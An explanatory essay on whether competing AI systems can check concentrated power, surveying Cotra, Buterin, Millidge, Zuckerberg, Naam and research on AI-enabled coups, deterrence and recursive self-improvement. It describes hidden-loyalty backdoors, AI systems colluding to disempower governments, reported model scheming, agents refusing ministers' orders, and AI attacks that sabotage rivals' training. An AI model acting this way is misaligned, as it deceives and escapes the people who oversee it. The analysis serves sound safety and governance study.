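# Competing AI systems as a check on concentrated power, and the risk that competition makes people obsolete

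## The proposal, the worry and where they came from

Plural AI is an arrangement in which independent rivals run several AI systems of roughly equal strength. Some writers call it multipolar AI, others "polytheistic" AI. Its supporters see it as protection against power concentration, in which a small group or a single AI system gains control over decisions that others can no longer contest. The usual objection is that competition pushes rivals to spend less time making their systems safe and to replace people with machines sooner than they otherwise would.

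Ajeya Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), a June essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, presents both the hope and the objection. She argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. They will need it to patch software as fast as other systems find holes in it, audit markets for very fast and subtle fraud, and filter propaganda. Everyone then depends on whoever supplies the defending systems. For the last couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the leading developers (those that train the most capable AI models), have stayed within a few months of one another. But if AI starts to speed up AI research itself, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability, and people might have to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect them from Claude. A company in that position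 could supply the police and the army with a system secretly loyal to its chief executive, or keep the system to itself and use it to build weapons.

The natural answer is to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra objects that a tighter race leaves "less slack to do alignment and control" and that such a tie would be hard to engineer anyway. Alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and control covers the precautions against a system that does not. Her "slack" is close to a safety margin, the time, money and capability that a developer gives up to lower the chance of a disaster. As a hypothetical example, a company two years ahead could spend six months on extra tests and still lead, but a company two weeks ahead could not. A close race therefore reduces the safety margin even as it protects outsiders from the leader. Cotra does not estimate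 how much slack would be lost, and she says the runaway lead depends on how fast AI comes to improve AI. She prefers rules on who may buy the companies' internal models and whom those models obey.

### Four kinds of competition

"Competition between AIs" can mean at least four things, and they do not rise and fall together.

AI companies compete for customers, investment and the technical lead. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He wrote that labs copy one another's innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is worth a great deal.

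States compete for military and economic strength by building power stations and data centres and by restricting chip exports. Cotra expects that they will eventually also compete with armed forces that depend wholly on AI. A government might well merge its domestic AI companies into one to win this contest, so more rivalry between states can reduce competition between companies.

Models compete as products, and a user can swap ChatGPT for Claude with little trouble. The number of models differs from the number of developers because one developer can sell several, and because some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were perhaps three months behind the best proprietary ones as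 of March 2026. If that is right, many operators can each run a system nearly as strong as the leader's, as long as three months remains a small gap.

The last kind is competition between agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two agents might haggle over a price for different owners or, in the extreme case, compete for resources without anyone instructing them. Zuckerberg wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that "check and compete with each other".

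One of Cotra's examples shows that states can remain rivals even when their AI systems do not. In it, the United States and China remain enemies and hand their militaries to AI systems that are both badly misaligned. Those systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even without sharing a goal. This is collusion, in which nominal rivals act together against those who rely on their rivalry. There could also be competition among agents but not among the companies that supply their models, if millions of agents bargained fiercely for their owners but all ran on the same company's model. Anyone who claims that competition will restrain AI, or that it will ruin safety work, therefore has to name the competitors before the claim can be tested.

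### From Bostrom to Buterin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. A singleton is a single agent with no rival able to resist its decisions, and a world that has one is unipolar. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts that outcome with a multipolar one, in which several powers persist and none dominates. A multipolar world becomes unipolar if one power gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals together. A singleton can be good or bad, and could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine.

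Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that a singleton could reassign the world's resources in any way, so everything would depend on the alignment its makers gave it at creation. People who expect property and capital to survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) are therefore assuming a plural world, where many independent agents trade peacefully under human governments and laws. Millidge distinguishes two kinds of plural world. In an "AI-oligopoly", a few distinct systems compete in a semi-stable balance; in a "fully diluted" world, almost infinitely many interact. The present market, with its handful of leading companies, looks like the oligopoly, but people's hopes for plural AI often assume the diluted version.

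Those hopes are at least as old as OpenAI. When its founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, they wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the press release with that wording for the Future of Life Institute, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it in the same form a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely". The edit does not necessarily reveal a motive, but the word matters to the argument because it limited how widely AI should be distributed.

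*OpenAI* (2015), an article in the electronics magazine Elektor, explained that the project arose from a concern that human-level AI would give the few people who controlled it great power over everyone else. OpenAI promised to open-source its results. The founders' announcement emphasized sharing more than competition. A laboratory with no need to earn a return would share what it made, and individuals would hold the power. People often confuse this with the idea that several strong developers should keep one another in check.

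Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the balance-of-power version its best-known statement in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board had tried and failed to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. He argued that even the worst empires of the past had limited reach and attention, so opponents could always regroup somewhere far away. Modern transport has mostly removed the limit on reach, and AI may remove the limit on attention. OpenAI at the time served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. Buterin worried that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep tight control of a whole country.

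He was therefore wary of entrusting superintelligence to one well-governed international body, a common plan among people worried about AI. Nobody seemed to trust any particular body with the job. He had run polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather have a corporation, a government or a multinational organisation monopolise advanced AI, or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine cases, and in seven of them by at least two to one. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2023) called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal", which seems fair, since they were small and the respondents were self-selected.

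Opponents of the single body mostly preferred what Buterin called polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies would deliberately develop many AIs so that none grew far stronger than the rest. A balance of power would then survive even superintelligence. Buterin himself feared an "inherently unstable equilibrium", though supporters of plural AI sometimes cite the passage as an endorsement. He drew on the experience of Ethereum, whose community had tried for years to stop any one program from running more than half of its network. The share of the dominant program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45% because people noticed the problem and coordinated against it. Market forces alone had not been enough, and many markets in the wider economy have turned out to be natural monopolies. He thought superintelligent systems that act independently of people would make the problem worse.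 If such systems can improve themselves, the strongest may pull ahead very quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than humans, no outside force remains to restore the balance.

In the Ethereum case, deliberate effort reduced one program's dominance, which should encourage anyone who wants a managed plurality of AI systems. But the analogy is limited, because that program could not rewrite itself and the people coordinating against it were still in charge.

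Buterin also doubted that humans would stay in charge even if the balance between AI systems held. In *Star Trek*, human crews give orders to very capable computers. He thought this could only be a brief transition, because the person giving the orders would know less and think less well than the machine receiving them. Under any degree of competition, he argued, civilisations in which humans play a secondary role would outperform those in which humans insist on control. Stable rivalry between superintelligent systems could therefore still leave people in the position of pets. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour the defender and, in the longer run, joining human minds more closely to machines. The first proposal depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend at the same level of technology. One of his models was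 Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade.

### The dispute in 2026

The balance-of-power idea gained a powerful supporter in July 2026, when Zuckerberg (2026) argued for it in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal article. He asked who would have access to superintelligence and proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He called it dangerous to think that only "an extreme concentration of power" could make AI safe (reported in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*). He recommended broad access to strong systems for cybersecurity, citing open-source software as a precedent, and wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment to address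 biological threats.

Zuckerberg's longer August essay for Meta argues through a thought experiment that a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He reasons the same way about hackers and businesses. He concludes that there can be no single benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to put some of them first. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said alongside the essay that it was releasing an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and would open a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks.

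Cotra's dilemma also appears in Zuckerberg's essay. He warns that any policy that delays American model releases, even by a month, could put American leadership at significant risk, but allows that if American labs were more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks might be safer. He is therefore arguing against pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, unless the lead is long enough to allow it. He also concedes that a lab will fall behind if it refuses to let its AI direct a good deal of computing power towards improving itself. A self-improving system, he says, might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt and so outweigh everyone else combined. He answers that Meta and like-minded companies must build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while people still direct the great majority of that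 capacity.

Critics objected both to the argument and to who was making it. The technology newsletter Platformer agreed that concentrated AI power is terrifying, but complained that Zuckerberg was asking who owns these systems instead of whether anyone can control them, just after revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards. The Week's *Meta*, a round-up of reactions, quoted Will Oremus of The Atlantic mocking the head of a $1.5 trillion company for posing as the "little guy". Meta clearly has an interest in the outcome, but that does not show that the argument is wrong.

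Naam, who favours the plural side, frames the choice as one between two visions of safety. In one, the most trustworthy people happen to be the first to build a single ultra-powerful system. In the other, a plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI. This describes the two hopes clearly, but it leaves out other options, such as a few closely regulated developers or a general delay of the sort Buterin's respondents preferred.

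### Obsolescence, unemployment and extinction

In both of his 2026 pieces, Zuckerberg wonders why anyone would rush to build AI while believing that it "will eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance". He is right to list these as separate losses. Human obsolescence means that production, decisions and government no longer need people, whether or not people remain well off.

Unemployment is narrower than obsolescence. Zuckerberg says that 90% of people farmed before the industrial revolution. Machines took over most of that work, but the economy still needed people for other things, as did armies and governments. People can also be obsolete while they are busy, if nothing depends on their doing the work. Iain Banks's Culture novels describe a civilisation of humans and superintelligent Minds in which people live comfortably for about 400 years and sometimes go on important missions.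 As Buterin reads the books, the missions serve the Minds' purposes, and a machine could do almost any of them better.

Obsolescence is also different from extinction, because obsolete people may be alive, healthy and rich. In Buterin's account of extinction, a superintelligent AI consumes the resources people live on, or kills people because they threaten it. Obsolescence doesn't require anyone to seize power either. It can happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps.

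Obsolescence affects the concentration of power, and Buterin gives the army as an example. A ruler who needs soldiers has to give them some reason to fight, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders. Buterin credits such people with preventing nuclear wars and letting the Berlin Wall open. A ruler with an army of robots would not face such refusals. Several governments, each with its own AI, could therefore keep one another in check while their own people lost the means to check them.

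## How rival AI systems are meant to stop anyone from taking control

Buterin's point that robot armies, unlike human soldiers, cannot refuse orders applies to anyone who wants to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described three ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

One route to taking control is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In an example Hadshar gave podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025, a head of state puts personally loyal systems into the armed forces, cancels elections and stays in office. Another route is hidden loyalty. In Cotra's example, a company supplies the police and the army with a system secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. The last route is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or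 a government have far stronger AI than everyone else and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

A second supplier of equally strong AI helps most when the danger is one group having exclusive access to such AI. If parliament and the courts can buy a model about as good as the one used by people plotting to take control, the plotters lose most of their advantage. But the second supplier has to be willing to sell. If both companies keep their best models for internal use, outsiders are about as exposed as they would be with only one company.

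A second supplier is a partial defence against hidden loyalties. A company that didn't build the suspect model can examine it, and if a government splits its purchases between suppliers, any one model with a hidden loyalty will control less. Hadshar considers audits for hidden loyalties helpful but narrow. She warns that they could shift the chance of a takeover from one actor to another without lowering it, for example by stopping a chief executive but leaving a president free to take control.

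Competition offers the least protection against openly loyal AI and may even make it easier to obtain. A president who wants obedient robot soldiers needs only one willing company, and he is more likely to find one among five companies than among two. To stop him, a country would need either to bind every supplier to a rule about whose orders military AI may follow, or to give a second branch of government a say in the purchase.

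Hadshar also worries about takeovers without a coup. Companies and governments with the equivalent of tens of millions of tireless workers could turn public opinion against their opponents and buy off anyone who might object. Elections would continue, but in her milder scenarios a fairly broad set of organisations would make the important decisions, and voters would have lost their say even if those organisations were fierce rivals.

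In the dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) strictly defines the condition that rivalry is supposed to maintain. The AI systems have different goals, each has only partial power to make and carry out decisions, and none can destroy or control another. Wu wants this to last for a significant time, though not forever. A sceptic would reply that the definition assumes what is in dispute, since a system that cannot destroy its rivals is already restrained. The practical question is what would keep it restrained.

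### Switching supplier

Customers can restrain a developer by switching to a competitor if it starts to slant its answers or threatens to cut off a ministry. Naam (2026), who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, relies heavily on this argument in *Plural AI*, an interview that the site Superalignment published in November. According to the site's summary of his views, language models lack the network effects that tied people to operating systems, so switching costs can stay near zero. He says that competition between several companies with closed models carries "way less risk" than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models further reduce the chance of monopoly.

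Someone who types questions into a chat window can plausibly switch AI companies with very little effort or expense. That is much less plausible for a tax office whose AI agents have rewritten its software, hold its passwords and keep its records in one company's format. The office also has to notice that something is wrong, and a hidden loyalty in the agents prevents that. Losing a contract is also a weak threat to someone who expects to control the treasury soon. Switching works best early, while the company still depends on its revenue and has not yet made itself hard to remove.

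A government could preserve the option by buying from several companies at once. Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill like an international version, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, in which a governing body contracts with several competing developers. Hadshar is sceptical of putting all development into one institution.

### Defending with equally strong AI

Naam's other main argument is that broad access to AI protects people because it lets them secure their own systems. He classes AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, not with nuclear weapons. A hospital can use a model that finds software vulnerabilities to fix its own, while a warhead would give it no such protection.

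Naam's fear of central control has a personal source. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after reaching America and reading uncensored books. In the interview, Naam read aloud from a 1501 papal bull in which Alexander VI declared that printing presses must be kept under full control because they could spread serious evils. Martin Luther later used the press to break the Church's monopoly. The story is a good reason to distrust rulers who call a technology dangerous, but AI may differ from printing in the respect that matters, which is how much harm one user can do before others can respond.

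Naam thinks software favours defenders in the long run, but he expects computer break-ins to get worse first because attackers adopt new tools sooner. He adds that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, not from open-weight models. If so, banning open-weight models would leave much of the problem in place.

This check depends on the balance between offence and defence, which differs by field. Programmers can fix a software flaw and distribute the fix everywhere within days, but nobody can do that for the human body. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, acknowledges that spreading AI-assisted biotechnology and hacking tools could let many groups launch attacks that threaten civilisation. Equal strength gives little protection in that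 case, because defenders have to stop every group, while an attacker has to succeed only once.

Some defences do not require a stronger AI. The post's example is seL4, an operating system core that gives each component access only to the parts of the machine it needs. Mathematical proofs guarantee this separation, so an intruder who breaks into one component cannot simply move on to the rest. Systems built on seL4 withstood attack in a challenge run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

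Hadshar argues that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have the best AI, as well as the executive, because checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. If a president's AI agents could draft and carry out a thousand orders in a week, judges reading at human speed would rule long after the damage was done. A strong model would let them keep up with the reading, but they would still need the legal power and the technical means to halt the agents while they decided.

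### Coalitions against a leader

Even the strongest system may be weaker than several others combined. In his essay on AI polytheism, Millidge illustrates this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, where larger empires grow faster and a good player soon overwhelms the computer's empires. Human opponents see this coming and form alliances against the leader. Suppose four AI systems have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15, and that strengths add up. The leader can beat any one of the others but loses to all three together, 40 against 60, so it has no decisive advantage.

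Millidge thinks such a balance could last, though his version is not very reassuring. In the games, shifting alliances usually harden into two blocs of nearly equal strength that stay at war indefinitely. He admits that the games exaggerate this, because players can talk to each other instantly and mostly want to win, whereas past empires communicated slowly and wanted other things besides relative power. AI systems may communicate more like the players than the empires, but nobody knows whether they would share the players' focus on winning.

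A coalition also needs members who can trust one another. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points to work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. Such a program could check beforehand how its partner would respond, and so agree to cooperate where two people would hesitate. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes a related hope of the researcher known as davidad. He once planned on the world coordinating to make everyone use AI safely, but he has given up on that. He now expects rogue systems, but also large numbers of aligned ones, which could use formal proofs to establish trust and band together in defence.

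Davidad expects the good systems to win this contest of alliances because they are all good in the same way, while rogue systems differ from one another. His argument assumes that different minds converge on goodness, which Gabriel Alfour sharply disputed in a published dialogue with him in January 2026. A simpler objection is that rogue systems need not share values to make a deal, as in Cotra's example of the American and Chinese military systems.

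A coalition against the leader can also fail because the leader pays potential members to stay out. Hadshar expects AI to bring enormous returns to capital, which could make many of today's powerful people richer even as they lose influence. The second-strongest company might prefer a guaranteed share of the leader's profits to a risky fight on behalf of everyone else.

### Deterrence between states

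*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. Knowing this, each state should be deterred from trying.

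The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but this scheme threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. A rival must therefore know roughly how far the project has got and be able to do enough damage to stop it. Both sides also need a similar idea of what would provoke an attack on the project.

Critics doubt that these conditions hold. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to see a rival's progress and could not count on sabotage to stop it. Unlike a missile launch, a better training algorithm changes nothing that a satellite can photograph, and a company that loses one data centre may have copies of its work in another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly anticipated the danger of escalation, since they wanted states to make clear what would provoke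 them and to build data centres away from cities.

The Foresight post treats the threat of attack as a reason to fear a single dominant project. Several countries already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and one might strike first if it merely believed another was about to take control. The post cites a projected 30% chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030 and raises the possibility that evident American supremacy in AI could itself start a war. The threat of attack can also keep the peace, but only if the leading state believes it, stops in time and can show that it has stopped.

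More openness would help with this, and Wu suggests a modest amount. Researchers whose work might lead to a decisive breakthrough would publish its general direction and possible consequences, but not the details, so that other countries could prepare countermeasures. They might have time, since Wu thinks the means to resist usually take less time to build than the means to dominate. Wu also thinks such limited disclosure would do a country little harm, because it would give others no new knowledge. The harm may be greater, because the general direction of a successful project is often what a competitor most wants to know.

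A state that falls behind can also steal a rival's AI. Patel (2026) interviewed Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies would no longer be able to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Such a theft would restore the balance between states, but it would also put a possibly uncontrollable system in two countries.

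None of this protects a country from its own government or supplier. A state could deter every foreign rival and still be taken over by someone who built a hidden loyalty into the software its ministries bought from a domestic company.

### Testing a rival's models

Naam would like developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". This could work because a company testing its own product has a commercial interest in releasing it, while a competitor has a commercial interest in finding faults. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a limited version in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released.

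The Foresight post adds that a single organisation would probably spend less on looking for faults than a whole field of them does, so an AI could deceive it more easily. The post also says that the public has often found problems in released models that the developers' own testers missed. Public use does expose ordinary faults, but it helps little with a model that its developer never releases, or with one that could do serious harm on its first day in use.

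Finding a hidden loyalty takes more than talking to the finished model. The loyalty might show only when a particular person gives a particular instruction, so the tester may need the trained parameters and records of the training data. These are what a company least wants a competitor to see, and the competitor has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. An independent body could hold the material and judge the results, but unless someone had the authority to stop the model's use, the developer could ignore the findings.

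### Several attempts at alignment

Millidge thinks a singleton is a terrible bet because alignment has to succeed the first time. If the researchers of 2015 had been asked to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors, he writes, they would almost certainly have failed. A few years of trial and error on weaker systems then produced methods that work reasonably well. In a plural world this trial and error could continue, because a flawed system would soon face better successors and its failure could not destroy everything else. Christiano's view of current methods supports this argument, since he thinks no single approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

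Some of this benefit does not require competition, since one careful company could also build a series of models and learn from each. Millidge's argument depends on early failures being survivable, and having rivals of similar strength is one way to make them so.

More systems also mean more chances to fail, as a commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* noticed. Suppose that each system has a 70% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. With three systems instead of one, the chance that at least one is aligned rises from 70% to about 97% (1 − 0.3³), but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Three systems are therefore much safer than one if a single aligned system is enough to contain the others, but if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it falls from 70% to 34%. Companies copy one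 another's methods, so their failures would not be independent, and both figures would move back towards those for a single system.

Millidge is hopeful about containment because societies already live with criminals and sociopaths, who do limited damage as long as most people are cooperative and attack is not much easier than defence. The commenter suggested that people might keep some influence even over superintelligent systems, since a group too weak to defeat either of two such systems could still decide which one won.

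Wu goes further, claiming that several systems are better for people than one in every case. In the worst case, no AI cares about people, who become slaves, then irrelevant, and die if they get in the way. Wu thinks extermination is less likely with several AIs, because one might protect people if their deaths would help a rival more than itself. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits. In the middle case, some systems support people, who can side with them against the rest. In the best case, every system means well, and if one misunderstood a request for happiness and began drugging the whole population, the others could stop it. Wu concludes that people should prefer competition between AIs, but concedes that people could still end up miserable.

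Wu gives good reasons to think that several hostile AIs could be less deadly than one, but the ranking is too confident because those reasons don't show that they must be. The fisherman in the proverb stands outside the fight, but people would be living in the middle of it and could die in a war between AIs even if none of the AIs meant to harm them. The AIs might also agree to divide the world's resources among themselves.

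Naam said he would change his preference for plural AI if he "really believed" that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Two weeks later Patel published Christiano's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This doesn't meet Naam's condition, because it is one expert's forecast and concerns overthrowing a government, not human extinction. It does show that whether a model could meet the condition is a live dispute. Even if one did, that alone would not justify a singleton, because other models of equal strength might be able to contain the dangerous one.

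### One supplier, then three

Suppose one company supplies all the AI agents that collect a country's taxes, pay benefits, dispatch the police and run the electricity grid, and the company's head has secretly arranged for them to obey him. One morning the agents stop taking instructions from ministers. The security service investigates with a model from the same company and learns nothing useful. A judge orders the company to restore control, but the police who would enforce the order wait for instructions from its software. The government could cut the power to the company's data centres, but benefits, police dispatch and the grid would all stop, and it no longer employs enough people who know how to run them by hand. The company head doesn't need soldiers because he can wait for ministers to accept his terms.

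Now suppose the government has three suppliers, but each has a monopoly on one service. Company A runs the grid, B handles taxes and benefits, and C dispatches the police. The state is better off than with a single supplier, because the police can still arrest A's chief executive. But he can black out the country in the meantime, and neither B nor C knows how to run the grid.

The result changes if all three companies share the work in every service. When A's agents disobey, ministers cancel their access and B and C take over. Each goes from a third of the work to half, so each needs 50% more computing capacity almost at once. The records must be in a format that all three can read, and the government, not A, must have the power to cancel access. Speed matters just as much. If A's agents need six hours to lock everyone else out and the handover takes two days, the government loses despite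 having three suppliers. If it has practised and can finish the handover in two hours, it probably wins, unless A's chief executive has already made a deal with the heads of B and C.

The same arrangement fails if the plotter is the president. The power to cancel a supplier's access is meant for disloyal suppliers, but he can use it to remove B and C, which are loyal, and keep the company that obeys him. To prevent that, cancellation would have to require the consent of a body he cannot dismiss, such as a court or the legislature.

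## When a small lead becomes a monopoly

The government with three suppliers could drop company A because B and C had models that were about as good. If A were three months ahead, ministers might barely notice the difference, or B and C might be helpless against A, depending on how long capability takes to double.

### Lead time and doubling time

A simple formula gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's:

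ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

For a lead of three months, the results are:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 4,000 times |

In the last row, three months means twelve weeks. A thirteenth week would raise the figure to about 8,000, so even a few days matter at that speed.

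The formula assumes that the follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader and that capability doubles at a steady rate. It also needs a measure of capability for which doubling makes sense, such as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time on this measure at roughly four months. At that rate, when the follower's model can manage 10-hour tasks, the leader's can manage 17-hour ones. That lead might win customers, but it probably wouldn't let anyone overpower a government.

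The steady rate is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose the leader's capability doubles in four months, then in two, then in one, and so on, and a follower takes the same path three months later. After four months the leader is 1.7 times as capable as the follower. After seven months it is 4 times as capable, and less than four weeks later about 24 times, although the lead is still three months. If the sequence continued, capability would become infinite at the end of the eighth month, so something would have to interrupt it before then.

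Growth that slows in percentage terms has the opposite effect. If capability rises by one unit a month, the leader has 12 units to the follower's 9 after a year and 24 to the follower's 21 after two. The lead is still three months, but it matters less because the leader's advantage has shrunk from 33% to about 14%.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Cotra warns about short leads because she expects AI to speed up AI research and so keep shortening the doubling time. She sees a "good chance" that a company with a lead of a few months when AI matches human researchers will quickly pull far ahead of its competitors.

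In his essay on AI polytheism, Millidge tentatively disagrees. To gain a runaway lead, a company would have to go through the loop many times before anyone else started. But developers commonly take three to six months to train a successor, so a company three months ahead would complete one round at most. The returns also seem to diminish. Developers must double their training resources for each further fixed cut in a model's prediction error, and algorithms have improved at a roughly constant yearly rate even though the field has grown rapidly. Even a very capable system would have to wait months or years for chips and power stations to be built.

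He admits that he may be relying too much on how AI companies work now. A future system might learn new skills while running, as people do, without anyone training a replacement. Developers can also improve the software around a model much faster than the model itself. And diminishing returns are not universal. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, though as far as he knows the industry's workforce did not grow exponentially the whole time.

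Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds a practical reason for doubt by arguing that putting more agents and computing power on a problem produces more repetition and waste. It predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, even with models central to their own development.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to turn this dispute into something measurable. They asked whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. This "self-sustaining acceleration" requires the following product to exceed 1:

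return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Efficiency means how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. Keeping up that pace has therefore taken a doubling of research effort for each doubling of efficiency. For AI to keep it up alone, the models produced by one doubling must at least double the effective research effort going into the next.

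They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many tests. They put the last term of the product at about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds roughly 4.5 points to the index. The remaining term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra index point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

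Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. They start from a 2026 survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points the index had risen since Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. The engineers would have had to report about a tenfold gain to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

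The loop therefore doesn't appear to be sustaining itself yet, but this is an average over 16 points, and the figure for the latest few could be higher. At the start of the period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was making better decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. However, faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for experiments that use scarce chips.

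Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a July note on the work (METR, 2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That level of confidence seems right, given how little the companies disclose about their research spending. The 9% figure is a reason to doubt that a runaway has begun, but it is weak evidence about what will happen next year.

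An acceleration could also be partial. If two steps of training cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other step's cost stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts" that later stall. They also think an early acceleration would be concentrated in work that computers can check easily, such as software and mathematics, while the wider economy changed more slowly. This might limit a leader's profits, but it would do less to protect competitors, because software is what one laboratory would use to break into another.

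### Attack time, defence time and the follower's delay

Even a vastly stronger system takes some time to disable its rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of this race in a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has two AI systems, both acting on their own and seeking power. The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence. A single winner emerges if

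attack time < lag + defence time

Here the lag is how much later the follower starts development. Both systems take equally long to become able to act, so that period doesn't affect the outcome. With a lag of 90 days and a defence that takes 30, the follower survives only if the leader's attack takes more than 120 days. In this model, a follower that prepares its defence as quickly as the leader prepares its attack still loses, because it starts later.

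Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave each quantity an average and some uncertainty. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner was practically certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, the probability of a single winner fell to about 0.3%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how long a superhuman system would need to attack another. They tentatively expect attacks to take less time than defences, partly because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. A defender with the resources to find and fix nearly every flaw does better.

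Faster AI progress does not change how many days competitors lag behind the leader, but it matters if stronger systems prepare attacks more quickly. Millidge thinks the fastest attack would probably be to hack competitors' computers and either delete their models or plant small errors that spoil training. He doubts that a leader could win political power or buy enough of the world's computing capacity in the few months before others caught up.

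In the model, a shortage of resources can also protect the follower. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, so the leader wins by one day. If both systems have fewer chips and everything takes 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75, but the lag is still 51. The follower's defence is now ready after 126 days, so the follower survives and the balance of power is preserved.

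More rivals make it harder for the leader to win, because it has to divide its resources and beat each rival before that rival can defend itself. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to be cautious, since it could be attacked while preparing its own attack. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that more projects also make it harder for humanity to avoid building power-seeking systems, so they may not make people safer overall.

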